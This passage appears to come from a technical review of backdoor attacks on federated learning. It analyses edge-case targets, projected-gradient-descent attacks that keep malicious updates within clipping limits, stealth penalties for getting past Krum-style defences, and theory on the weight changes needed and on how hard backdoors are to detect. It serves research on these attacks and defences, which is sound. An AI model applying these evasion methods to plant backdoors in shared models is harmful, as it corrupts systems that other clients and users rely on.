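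Dai and Li designed an attack based on this finding. The attacker first trains the part of the network that turns images into internal representations, so that the target images are represented far from ordinary cars and close to birds. The attacker then freezes that part and trains only the classifier on top. Across several image datasets, with norm clipping in place, backdoor accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold for 1.2 to 4 times as many rounds after the last malicious update as it did with earlier attacks. The attack changes how the network represents the target images but not how often they occur. This suggests that similarity to honest data matters separately from rarity, and that rare inputs make good targets partly because they tend to be dissimilar. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theory, in which a backdoor requires a larger change in the weights when the network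 represents target inputs similarly to ordinary ones.

### Giving honest clients some of the rare examples

Wang and colleagues tested how honest data affects the attack by dividing the rare examples between the attacker and some of the honest clients, whose examples were correctly labeled. The attacker kept 100%, 50% or 10% of them. When it kept 50%, about 2% of honest clients shared the rest, and when it kept 10%, about 5% did. The attacker changed only its data and took part once every ten rounds, or once every four on ImageNet.

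On all five tasks, the attack became weaker as honest clients held more of the rare examples. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that purely edge-case attacks are the strongest, and believe the attack weakens because honest training on correct labels erases the backdoor. They stress that the attack was still fairly strong in the 50% case.

This surprised one of the conference's reviewers, who had expected a much lower backdoor accuracy with equal numbers of right and wrong labels and wondered whether the way the examples were spread across clients explained it. The participation schedule supports that suspicion. On CIFAR-10 the server selects ten of 200 clients per round, so a given honest client takes part about once in 20 rounds, while the attacker takes part once in ten. In the 50% case, the wrongly labelled aircraft enter training about twice as often as the correctly labelled ones.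 On EMNIST an honest client takes part only about once in 113 rounds, so each of the attacker's examples enters training roughly eleven times as often as an honest client's. The correct labels clearly outnumber the wrong ones only in the 10% case on CIFAR-10, by about 4.5 to one. The result shows that a few honest holders don't stop a frequent attacker, but not what would happen if right and wrong labels entered training equally often.

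The test also changes two things at once. An attacker who gives up 90% of the aircraft images has about 78 left for training instead of 784, and having fewer images could weaken the attack even if honest clients did nothing to counter it.

The Reddit version may avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues distributed sentences with the same opening but a positive ending among the 80,000 clients, with 40,000 copies in one case and 72,000 in the other, and do not mention reducing the attacker's own 100 copies. With ten clients per round in this test, about 50 or 90 positive copies would enter training for every 100 negative ones. The attack still weakened, which is better evidence that correct examples erase the backdoor, although it comes from memorised sentences rather than new images.

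### How much clean data to mix in

Like Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues mixed backdoor and ordinary examples to preserve main-task accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they varied the proportions for a data-only attacker who took part every ten rounds. The backdoor was weak when the attacker's data contained too few aircraft images or nothing else. They report that all their attacks perform well when more than half of the attacker's data are rare. A smaller share can apparently work too, because their EMNIST attacker mixed 66 church-record 7s with 100 ordinary digits, so only about 40% of its data were rare.

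Mixing clean data with rare data also affects the update norm. Training on rare data alone moves the model far from w, and Wang and colleagues consider some clean data essential for getting past Krum and similar rules, even where rare data alone would plant the backdoor just as well. On CIFAR-10, however, the data-only attacker's mixed-data updates were usually still too long to pass Krum and Multi-Krum, and an attacker who can change only the data has no direct way to shorten them.

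Dai and Li also found that too high a share of target images weakens the backdoor, but they saw this at a much lower share. Their attacker had seven striped-wall images and trained in batches of 64. With more target images per batch, average backdoor accuracy fell and the backdoor disappeared sooner. They argue that a model trained with too few ordinary cars never learns to tell the target cars from the rest, so later training on ordinary cars overwrites the backdoor. With only seven images, a higher share also means repeating the same pictures more often, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. The two results are compatible because Dai and Li measured how long a backdoor survived after a single replacement, while Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at the end of a long series of attacks.

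In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report an exception to the claim that purely rare data work poorly. On one task, training on rare data alone made the attack slightly more effective, which surprised them. They guess that this backdoor is easy to insert. They call the task Task 1, their name for the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the appendix heading and the figure caption refer to Tasks 2 and 4, the digits and the tweets. The exception is probably the digit task, since the main text reports the opposite result for CIFAR-10. If so, the best mixture depends on the backdoor, and an attacker would have to find it by trial and error.

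Wang and colleagues also use the mixing experiment to explain why earlier data-only attacks failed. They think the attackers used too few rare examples. This is plausible, but hard to separate from other differences between the studies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 31% backdoor images, but they had only 27 green cars to train on and averaged their results over 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues had 784 aircraft images and ran their attacks for about 500 rounds.

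### Problems with the definition

Taken literally, the definition excludes almost nothing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. Any particular photograph of an ordinary car therefore has a minute probability, as does any photograph of a Southwest aircraft, and both would satisfy P_X(x) ≤ p for any threshold someone would reasonably choose.

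The density check is more useful because it compares candidates with ordinary data instead of estimating the probability of a single image. But it has no natural cut-off, and Wang and colleagues don't propose one. It also can't enforce the condition that p is above zero, because a Gaussian mixture assigns some density to every possible input. An image of pure static would count as very rare but not impossible. One reviewer asked whether essentially any data from outside MNIST, including CIFAR photographs or deliberately crafted images, would look just as rare as ARDIS, and found the construction "loosely defined". Another asked whether the five sets were as improbable as the paper's theory assumes. The density plot covers only ARDIS, so it can't answer that question for the other four.

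A photograph of an aircraft would count as edge-case data for a digit classifier, but it would be a poor backdoor target because nobody has a reason to give the classifier one. The definition omits the requirement that real users sometimes supply the input, although all five chosen targets meet it.

Excluding p = 0 causes a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe their targets as in-distribution, but they justify calling them edge cases on the grounds that the original datasets do not contain them. CIFAR-10, for instance, contains no Southwest aircraft. If P_X describes the data that the simulated clients actually hold, the targets have probability zero and the definition rules them out. If P_X describes all possible photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the targets are merely rare, but the clients' data are not a faithful sample of P_X. The church-record digits, which come from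 ARDIS, are the hardest to defend as in-distribution because the dataset's creators report that it differs from MNIST.

This matters more for the argument about detection than for the attack. The server couldn't screen the clients' training data for foreign images anyway, but someone running the finished model could screen inputs as they arrive, and would catch a target from outside the distribution more easily than a rare one from within it.

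A definition of rarity closer to what the experiments test would measure how often honest clients hold inputs that the network represents similarly to the target. If one client in 1,000 holds such an input and the server selects ten clients per round, a correctly labeled example enters training about once in 100 rounds. Rarity in this sense depends on the clients and the network as well as the image.

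Edge-case backdoors overlap with the semantic backdoors of 2018, such as the one for cars with racing stripes, but they require rare inputs. A semantic backdoor needs a recognisable feature, which may be common, such as a car being red. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, treats edge-case attacks as one kind of semantic attack, with a particular policy for choosing which inputs to mislabel.

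Earlier experiments had already used rare targets. Like the Southwest aircraft, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green cars, striped cars and cars against striped walls were absent from the honest clients' training data. The researchers noted that this was not essential, and that a backdoor resembling honest data would still work but fade sooner. Wang and colleagues made rarity the criterion for choosing a target, and showed that with such a target a repeated attack can succeed by changing only the data. Data poisoning failed on green and striped cars, which suggests that absence from the honest clients' data is not enough for such an attack to succeed.

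Backdoor targets do not always need to be rare. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presents an attack that uses common, natural-looking features, such as a person wearing sunglasses, and reports high backdoor accuracy under plain averaging, Multi-Krum and three other aggregation rules. But the attacker must control training to separate the target inputs from ordinary ones inside the network and to add a penalty that keeps its update close to honest updates. The optimisation therefore creates some of the separation that rare inputs may have from the start.

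## Projected gradient descent around the global model

A rare target helps a backdoor survive honest training, but it doesn't make the malicious update small enough to pass defenses such as Krum. An attacker with full control of training can set a maximum distance from the global model and use projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the model back within that limit whenever training takes it too far.

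### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a radius δ. All models within a distance δ of the global model w form a ball centred on w, and the attacker searches this ball for a model that carries the backdoor:

1. Start at v = w.
2. Take one or more ordinary training steps on a mixture of clean and backdoor examples.
3. Measure the distance ‖v − w‖. If it is greater than δ, replace v with w + δ(v − w)/‖v − w‖. Otherwise keep v.
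4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and finish with step 3 so that the final model lies inside the ball.

The projection formula in step 3 keeps the direction from w to v but shortens the distance to δ, which gives the point of the ball nearest to v. In the earlier toy model, w = (2, 1) and the radius is 0.5. If training reaches v = (2.6, 1.8), the difference from w is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection halves this difference and returns (2.3, 1.4).

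A single projection has the same effect as norm clipping, so an attacker who trains freely and projects once at the end gains nothing over letting the server clip the update. The benefit comes from continuing to train after a projection. The next steps start at the edge of the ball, and repeated projection removes their outward component, so the model moves along the edge towards parameters that make the backdoor work better.

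Suppose a and b are the changes to two parameters, and the model's error on the backdoor examples is (a − 3)² + 16(b − 1)². The error is 25 at w, where both changes are zero, and falls to 0 at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from w. If the radius is 1, free training followed by one projection ends at (0.95, 0.32), with an error of 11.7. PGD ends at (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 6.4. Both models are 1 away from w. Free training with one projection mostly changes a, which is further from its optimal value, while PGD changes b more, because a small change in b reduces the error faster.

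### A radius set by the server's limit

Sun and colleagues described this attack in 2019 as the "norm bounded backdoor attack", and Wang and colleagues credit them with the idea. The attacker wants to scale up the malicious update by a factor γ, but the server clips any update longer than M. The attacker therefore trains inside a ball of radius M/γ around the global model, so that the scaled update has length at most M and clipping leaves it unchanged.

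In Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker projects during training and scales the update afterwards. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reverses this order, describing PGD as projecting updates that the attacker has already boosted. If the projection were done only once, at the end, it would be ordinary clipping.

The paper gives the attacker several advantages. The attacker knows M and has clean examples from the same distribution as the honest clients' data, although the paper admits these may be hard to obtain in practice. If the server selects several attackers in one round, they coordinate and divide the update evenly.

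The test used EMNIST handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with roughly 100 images each. The server selected 30 writers as clients per round, and each client trained a small convolutional network for five passes over its own images. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by certain target writers as 1s. Most tests had 30 target writers, with about 300 images in total. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled target images, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had excluded such images from honest clients' data.

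To test clipping, Sun and colleagues placed one attacker in every round, the equivalent of compromising 3.3% of the clients, or about 112 writers. They tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10, which correspond to radii of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 before scaling. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. The effect was small because at least 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, so the server rarely had to clip them.

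A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself. Adding Gaussian noise to each parameter weakened the backdoor further without much loss of main-task accuracy. The amount of noise is uncertain because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, more than six times as large. Sun and colleagues offer no method for choosing either the bound or the noise.

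Success also depended heavily on the share of attackers. The experiments compared an attack in every round (3.3% of clients) with one every ten rounds (0.33%), both with a bound of 10 and with no restriction on the attacker. The backdoor became less effective once the share of attackers fell below 1%. Attacks at fixed intervals did slightly better than attacks by randomly selected clients.

The attack also became harder as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 20, 30 and 50, with the bound fixed at 10. Sun and colleagues give two reasons: a network of fixed size has to learn more exceptions, and honest clients hold more correctly labelled target images that can repair the damage. The test changes both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

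Sun and colleagues' conclusion that clipping considerably limits known attacks therefore rests on one dataset and on fairly ordinary 7s, unlike the church-record 7s that Wang and colleagues later chose. They also expected stronger attacks to exist. An attacker might search directly for the most harmful update within the bound, without scaling, or plan a series of updates over several rounds.

### Three attacks that move the average equally far

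Wang and colleagues use PGD in two ways. In the PGD attack without replacement, the attacker sets the radius of the ball around the global model to a good guess at the server's clipping threshold, trains inside the ball and sends the model without scaling the update. In the PGD attack with replacement, which follows Sun and colleagues' version, the attacker trains inside a much smaller ball and scales up the update before sending it. Like model replacement, the second attack requires a good estimate of the scaling factor.

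Suppose the server selects ten equally weighted clients and clips updates to a length of 2, and that the honest updates cancel. An attacker must then scale its update by ten to replace the global model fully.

- With ordinary model replacement, the attacker trains freely and multiplies the update by ten. The server clips it to 2, and averaging divides it by ten, so the global model moves 0.2.
- With PGD without replacement, the attacker trains within a radius of 2. The update is at most 2 long and passes unclipped, and the global model moves at most 0.2.
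- With PGD with replacement, the attacker trains within a radius of 0.2 and multiplies the update by ten. It is again at most 2 long, and the global model moves at most 0.2.

The three attacks have the same reach, but they use it differently. The table applies them to the error function from the earlier example, which starts at 25:

| Attack | Radius during training | Backdoor error of the attacker's own model | Movement of the global model | Backdoor error of the next global model |
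|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped replacement | None | 0 | 0.2 | 21.9 |
| PGD without replacement | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 21.1 |
| PGD with replacement | 0.2 | 19.1 | 0.2 | 19.1 |

The ranking of the attacks on the attacker's device reverses on the server. Free training produces a perfect backdoor at a distance of 3.16 from w, but clipping and averaging move the global model only 0.2 toward it. PGD with replacement produces the worst model on the attacker's device, but is the only one of the three attacks whose model matches the global model after averaging. The global model moves 0.2 with or without the projection, but the projection changes the effect of that movement.

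In this example, even the best movement of 0.2 leaves most of the error, because there is no good backdoor close to w. PGD with replacement can succeed in one round only if a real network has such a backdoor.

An attacker can get past this limit by taking part in several rounds, because the ball is centred on the current global model and moves with it. In the toy example, 16 clipped replacements could cover the whole distance of 3.16 if honest training undid none of the movement. An attacker who takes part every ten rounds would need about 160 rounds. A carefully chosen direction therefore helps most when the attacker expects to be selected only once or a few times.

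### How small the radii were

Wang and colleagues list the radii they used in their own tests on three tasks:

| Task | Server's clipping threshold | Radius without replacement | Radius with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2 | 2 against clipping; 0.5 or 1.5 at the start against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA | 0.1 against clipping; 0.083 against the others |
| EMNIST digits | 2 | 1.5 against clipping; 1 against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA | 0.3 against clipping; 0.25 against the others |
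| Sentiment140 tweets | 1.5 | 1 | 0.01 |

They found that attacks with carefully tuned radii could pass all the defences they tested, so these figures give some idea of how small a radius was enough. The CIFAR-10 network has more than four million parameters, so a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over them would move each by less than 0.00005. However, a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the size of honest updates on the same task, so 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with 0.01 on tweets.

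The lengths of the scaled updates can be checked against the clipping thresholds. With ten equally weighted clients, a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 gives an update of length 1, and a radius of 0.01 on tweets gives 0.1. Both are well below the thresholds. On EMNIST, where the server selects 30 clients, a radius of 0.3 gives a length of 9 with equal weights. The attacker holds 166 images while an average client holds about 100, which lowers the scaling factor to about 19 and the length to about 5.6, still nearly three times the threshold of 2. Either the experiment used a smaller scaling factor than the formula gives, or the server clipped the update. The EMNIST radius is therefore poor evidence that a fully scaled update fitted within the threshold.

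Wang and colleagues had to tune the radius to the defence. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 2 worked against clipping but failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so they reduced it until the malicious update was hard to distinguish from the honest ones. Researchers can rerun a simulation until they find a radius that works, but a real attacker would have to guess it or learn from failed attempts in earlier rounds.

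A shorter update can pass Krum, which scores updates by their squared distances to their neighbours, because it can lie nearer the middle of the group. Suppose all honest updates have length 1 and point at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two is then 2. A malicious update of length 0.5, at right angles to all of them, has a squared distance of only 1.25 from each, so it gets a better score than any honest update. Honest updates that share a direction lie closer together, which reduces this advantage and can remove it.

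On CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, Wang and colleagues also shrank the radius during the attack, multiplying it by 0.998 each round. After 500 rounds it was about 37% of its original size. They report that shrinking the radius helped hide the attack. The honest clients' learning rate fell by the same factor each round, so their updates probably became shorter too, and a malicious update of constant length would have become easier to notice.

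### How often to project

Wang and colleagues found that projecting once every ten training steps worked better than projecting after every step. Between projections, the attacker's model could leave the allowed ball around the global model.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) similarly report in *RoFL* that the attack had a higher success rate than with the strict limit when the attacker projected onto a ball 20% larger and scaled the update to the permitted length only after the last training step. For a bound of 5 and a scaling factor of 100 on CIFAR-10, the attacker trained within a radius of 0.06 instead of 0.05.

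A possible explanation is that strict projection cancels progress before it can add up. A few uninterrupted steps let the model leave the ball and return at a better point on its edge. This would make no difference in the toy example, where the error function has a single valley and PGD finds the best point anyway. A neural network's error surface is much less regular, and the attacker trains for a limited number of steps.

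Projecting less often stops helping at some point, because an attacker who projects only once, at the end, is doing ordinary clipping. The best interval must lie between projecting after every step and projecting once, and it probably depends on the learning rate, since larger steps take the model further outside the ball.

### A limit compared with a penalty

Constrain-and-scale also keeps the malicious model close to the global model, but by adding a distance penalty to the training objective. The two methods can produce the same model. If the attacker in the toy example adds 4(a² + b²) to the error and minimises the sum, the result is (0.6, 0.8), which PGD also found with a radius of 1.

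With PGD, the attacker sets the distance from w directly instead of finding the right penalty weight by trial and error. A weight of 2 instead of 4 gives a model 1.34 away from w, which exceeds a limit of 1, and a weight of 8 gives one only 0.75 away, which leaves a quarter of the permitted distance unused. For neural networks, the two methods may find different models even at the same distance.

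Bhagoji and colleagues used a penalty with a different centre. Write Δ for the malicious update and Δ_prev for the honest clients' combined update in the previous round. Their attacker minimises

λ L_target + L_train + ρ‖Δ − Δ_prev‖,

where L_target is the error on the images the attacker wants misread and L_train is the error on ordinary data. The factor λ, which makes up for averaging, was 10 in their tests with ten clients, and ρ was 0.0001.

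PGD keeps the attacker's model close to the global model, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues' penalty favours moving with the other clients. Early in training, when honest clients take a large step in a shared direction, a very short update could look odd, so the penalty's centre, Δ_prev, is probably the better disguise. Near convergence, honest updates largely cancel, so Δ_prev is short and the two centres almost coincide. PGD needs less information, because the server sends w to every selected client. A client can work out Δ_prev only if it took part in the previous round or can otherwise see successive global models.

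In Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating version, the attacker applies the boost λ after each backdoor step, then takes ten steps for stealth. The distances between the resulting malicious update and the honest updates overlapped with the distances among the honest updates.

They also tested this alternating method against Krum. Because Krum adopts a single update instead of averaging them, a boosting factor of 2 was enough, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the attacker boosted the backdoor but ignored stealth, Krum selected the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, but the global model's ordinary accuracy became extremely low.

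One of their less successful variants bears on Sun and colleagues' suggestion to find the most harmful update directly. The attacker included the server's averaging in the training objective and searched for an update that would work after the server had divided it. This was more complicated and less effective than scaling up the update after training. In principle it can find the same update, but averaging also shrinks the gradient that guides the search. The attack succeeded in only 4 of 10 rounds and needed about 2,000 steps, roughly four times as long as an honest client's training.

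Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Bhagoji and colleagues' method makes the model forget what it has learned, so the attacker must take part in every round to keep the backdoor. They were defending a competing method, but one of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests partly supports them. In that test, which had 100 clients and selected a tenth of them per round, the backdoor was missing in some rounds that had only honest participants, though the attack still achieved its aim by the end of training. Most of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests also targeted a single image, which is easier than targeting a whole group of unseen inputs.

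A penalty has a clear advantage over a ball around w because it can cover several properties of the update at once, while the ball limits only distance. *DarkFed* (2024), a later attack that needs no real training data, uses one penalty term for the size of the update and another for its cosine similarity to honest updates. For the second term, the attacker estimates how similar honest updates normally are.

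### What the ball leaves unconstrained

Projection limits an update's length but not its direction, so a rule that compares updates with each other may still single it out. *MARS* distinguishes defences that limit norms, defences that look for outliers, and defences that look for suspicious agreement between updates. The last kind works because several attackers with the same backdoor tend to send updates that point in similar directions or activate similar neurons, and keeping each update short does not hide this similarity.

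The Euclidean norm combines changes across the whole network, so a radius of 2 allows the attacker to change one parameter by 2, or four million parameters by 0.001 each. Lycklama and colleagues compared a scaled malicious update with an honest one in a single-shot attack on a digit classifier. In the malicious update, 81.8% of the parameters changed by more than 0.01, compared with 0.87% in the honest update. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked when the attacker scaled only the largest 10% of the changes and kept the rest within a limit on each parameter, but it failed completely when the attacker scaled 2% or less.

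*Neurotoxin* (2022) describes an attack that uses this freedom by applying PGD with a different allowed region. The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to find the parameters that honest clients changed most, then projects its own changes onto the remaining parameters. Most of the norm of a typical honest update is in a small number of parameters, so the attacker can avoid the ones where honest training is most likely to overwrite the backdoor while giving up only a few. This constraint is meant to make the backdoor last longer and doesn't by itself limit the norm of the update, but an attacker could also project the model onto a ball around the global model.

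Two models at the same distance from the global model w can respond very differently to the same input, which makes the attack possible. Staying inside the ball doesn't guarantee good main-task accuracy either, so the attacker still has to include clean data in training. It does indirectly help the attacker pass accuracy checks on the submitted model, because even the scaled-up model is no further from w than the server's limit.

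A small radius can also make a backdoor easier to remove. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of backdoors that stay close to honest updates, though they measure closeness from the honest clients' average update, not from w. They reason that a server with a small clean dataset can train the global model a little further, which pulls the weights towards those of a clean model, and that a small malicious change takes less training to undo. With 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, they removed a trigger-based backdoor planted by one malicious client out of 20.

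That attacker had not adapted to the defence and did not use PGD, so the result supports the argument only indirectly. The server's clean images are also unlikely to include a rare target, so it might survive such training for the same reason it survives honest training.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that when attackers hide one anomaly but keep the backdoor effective, other anomalies can appear or grow stronger, for example in the structure of the update or its consistency over time. A server that checks only norms would miss these, and one that uses secure aggregation may not see the individual updates it would need to detect them.

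## Why a small change in the weights can be enough

The radii in Wang and colleagues' PGD attacks allow only tiny changes to each weight, but these can add up. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of 512 inputs, and a target image sets all of them to 1. Raising every weight by 0.01 raises the sum by 5.12, although the change to the weights has a Euclidean length of only 0.23. Doing this without disturbing the output for other images is difficult. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about when it is possible, and give two propositions about how hard the resulting backdoor is to find. All three concern the finished model, so they apply to any attack that changes a model's weights, federated or not.

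### Turning adversarial examples into a weight change

Theorem 1 is about fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Layer l multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_l, and the theorem assumes that none of these matrices can lengthen a vector. It also assumes that every target input has an adversarial example, meaning that adding some perturbation of length at most ε to the input makes the original network give the attacker's label.

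The proof moves the effect of these perturbations from the inputs into the weights of a single layer:

1. Record the vector that reaches layer l for each clean and target input. These vectors are the activations.
2. For each target, also record the activation that its adversarial version would produce.
3. Find new weights W_l′ that give every clean activation its old output, and give every target activation the output that its adversarial version had under the old weights.

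The later layers stay the same, so the network treats the clean inputs exactly as before and gives the unmodified targets the attacker's label.

Let Δ = W_l′ − W_l be the weight change, x_i the activation for input i, and e_i the difference that the adversarial perturbation makes to that activation. Step 3 requires Δx_i = 0 for clean inputs and Δx_i = W_l e_i for targets. If the activations are the rows of a matrix X, and the e_i are the columns of a matrix E (with zeros for clean inputs), these equations become

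ΔXᵀ = W_l E.

When XXᵀ is invertible, the smallest solution is

Δ = W_l E(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

With k targets, the size of this change satisfies

max ‖W_l e_i‖/‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√k/ρ,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of a target i and a clean input j, and ρ is the smallest singular value of X. A small ρ means that some combination of the activations nearly cancels out.

The upper bound is a product of three factors. W_l contributes at most 1 because it does not lengthen any vector, E contributes at most ε√k because no earlier layer can enlarge a perturbation, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹X contributes 1/ρ. The lower bound comes from subtracting a clean equation from a target equation, which gives Δ(x_i − x_j) = W_l e_i. If the activations x_i and x_j are close together, Δ must be large to turn their short difference into the required output change. Wang and colleagues measure Δ by the largest factor by which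 it can stretch a vector, but both bounds also hold for its Euclidean length, which is the update norm if the attacker changes only this layer.

The lower bound printed in the theorem differs from the one in its proof. The printed numerator is the whole output for the adversarial example, while the proof uses only the change in output. The printed version is false. For example, a unit with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5 for both a clean activation (1, 0) and a target activation (0, 1), and the label changes at 0.55. Moving the target to (0.1, 1.1), a distance of about 0.14, raises its output to 0.6. Changing the weights to (0.5, 0.6) also raises the original target's output to 0.6, and this change has length 0.1. The printed lower bound would require a weight change of length at least 0.42, which also exceeds the theorem's own upper bound of 0.14.

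### A two-dimensional case

The effect of a target's position is easiest to see with one clean activation, (1, 0), and one target activation, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between them. The attacker wants to change the target's output by c. To leave the clean output alone, the weight change must have the form (0, d). It changes the target's output by d sin θ, so the smallest possible change has length

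c/|sin θ|.

For c = 1, assuming that an adversarial perturbation of length 1 produces the required change in output:

| Angle θ | Proved lower bound | Smallest weight change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.93 | 2 | 2.73 |
| 10° | 5.74 | 5.76 | 8.11 |
| 1° | 57.3 | 57.3 | 81.0 |

A small change in the weights is enough to insert the backdoor when the target activation is at a right angle to the clean activation. The required change grows without limit as the target activation approaches the clean one. The theorem therefore supports using edge-case data, provided that the network represents rare inputs differently from common ones.

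The weight change needed depends on the direction of the target's activation as well as its distance from the clean activation. A target at (2, 0) is a full unit away from the clean activation, but the two point in the same direction, so no weight change can alter the target's output while preserving the clean one. With several clean activations, the size of the weight change needed for one target equals the required output change divided by the length of the part of the target's activation that no linear combination of clean activations can reproduce. A target is therefore easier to attack when that part is longer.

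### How wide the layer must be

XXᵀ is invertible only if no activation is a linear combination of the others, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are clean and target points together. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 512 inputs, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, and the attacker's 784 aircraft pictures alone are too many. The tweet classifier's last layer has 200 inputs for 200 target tweets, so adding even one clean tweet would exceed the limit. Most of the CIFAR-10 network's other layers are convolutional, and the theorem as stated does not cover them.

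A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted the condition for a different reason. The activations of trained networks tend to be highly correlated and low-rank, which could make the upper bound vacuous. In reply, Wang and colleagues checked a fully connected network 2,000 units wide, trained on MNIST. For 1,000 random images, the raw pixels had rank 574, but the first layer's activations had the full rank of 1,000. The condition can therefore hold for a wide layer and a modest number of images.

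Full rank doesn't guarantee a small weight change, though. In the two-dimensional case, X has full rank at an angle of 1°, but ρ is only 0.012 and the upper bound on the weight change is 81 times the perturbation. Adding more clean points can lower ρ but never raise it. The number of targets, k, also matters, since √k is 28 when k is 784.

Wang and colleagues also write that their theory is supported by the fact that attacks with too few rare examples are weak. It's hard to see how, since the upper bound grows with the number of targets. Extra examples probably help because the backdoor has to work on new aircraft photographs, whereas the theorem covers only the points in X.

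Wang and colleagues' experiments with network size fit the theory better. A data-only attack on CIFAR-10 worked better when they doubled the width of the convolutional layers and worse when they halved it. The tweet classifier also became harder to attack as they reduced its width from 200 to 25. This agrees with the idea that spare directions help an attacker, but larger networks are also better at memorising arbitrary labels, so the experiments do not test the rank condition itself.

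A backdoor can still exist when the condition fails, because the theorem requires every clean output to stay exactly the same, while an attacker only needs most clean labels to stay the same. Suppose a layer has two inputs, the clean activations are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the target's activation is (0, 1). The condition fails because there are three points in only two dimensions. But a weight change of (0, 1) raises the target's output by 1 and moves each clean output by only 0.1, which may not change any clean label.

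In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) treat this case more generally by deriving the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen set of outputs. If no change produces those outputs exactly, the same formula gives the smallest of the changes that minimize the total squared error. They also note that matching the outputs exactly can require a large weight change for a negligible improvement when it involves directions in which the activations have only tiny components. An attacker who tolerates small errors can avoid that large change.

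They also prove a lower bound for changes to several layers at once. Let γ be the margin between the correct label's score and the highest other score, and let L be an upper bound on how fast the scores change with the weights. Any weight change that alters the predicted label must have a Euclidean length of at least γ/(√2 L). If only the last layer changes, L is the length of the activation that enters it. With a margin of 2 and an activation of length 10, the weight change must have a length of at least about 0.14. The bound doesn't depend on the clean data, so it limits how small a backdoor's weight change can be but gives no reason to prefer rare targets.

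### Existence is not the same as training

Even where its assumptions hold, Theorem 1 shows only that suitable weights exist. PGD has to find them from examples in a limited number of steps, and it changes all the layers together. The theorem gives a figure to compare with a radius such as 0.1 only if someone measures ε and ρ for the trained network. It also does not cover what happens after the attacker sends the update, when the server averages it with others and honest clients continue training.

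*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that ordinary training can find an unused direction in linear models. The attacker adds one example to the training data of a linear regression or classification model. If the clean data have no component in some direction, the attacker places the example there and makes it large enough to overcome the penalty that keeps the weights small. Training then splits into two independent problems, one for the clean data and one for the poisoned example, so the resulting model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as a model trained without the poisoned example.

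The attack can still succeed when the clean data use the chosen direction, and Peinemann and colleagues prove a limit on how much it harms clean predictions. They also cite an earlier result that, for normally distributed clean data, the best direction for a backdoor is the one in which the data vary least. This is more realistic than requiring a direction that the clean data don't use at all. But the proof assumes that the attacker adds a pattern to the input at test time and that one party trains the whole model, so it doesn't cover natural targets or federated averaging.

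Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from Theorem 1 that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem. Under the rank condition, this follows if a defence must ensure that no backdoored model exists near the global model. A federated server has an easier task, because it only needs to stop the attacker from moving the global model to a nearby backdoored one. Rejecting a malicious update does that without making the network more robust to adversarial examples.

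The theorem's construction doesn't really depend on adversarial examples either. In step 2, the attacker could use the activation of a real truck instead of a slightly altered aircraft, and the equations would still have a solution because of the rank condition. But the bound on the weight change would be much larger, since the "perturbation" would be the whole difference between the aircraft and truck pictures.

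### Finding a backdoor as a logic puzzle

A defender may have a finished network f and a correct reference function g, and want to know whether they differ on at least one input with coordinates between 0 and 1. In Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that anyone who could always solve it quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known algorithm solves this quickly for every list.

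The proof turns the clauses into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each input x, the first layer computes max(2x − 1, 0), which is 1 when the variable is true, and max(1 − 2x, 0), which is 1 when it is false. The network then adds the three values that match a clause's terms and caps the sum at 1. If S is the total over all m clauses, the output is

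f = max(S − m + 1, 0).

Suppose the two clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c". For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the first clause has the value 1 and the second has the value 0, so the output is max(1 − 2 + 1, 0) = 0. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, both clauses have the value 1 and the output is 1.

The reference network g always outputs 0, so f and g differ if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Fractional inputs can't make them differ when no such assignment exists, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers f's output, and once every input is 0 or 1, a positive output means every clause is true. A satisfying assignment works like a backdoor trigger, and a defender who could always tell whether such a trigger exists could solve any 3-SAT problem.

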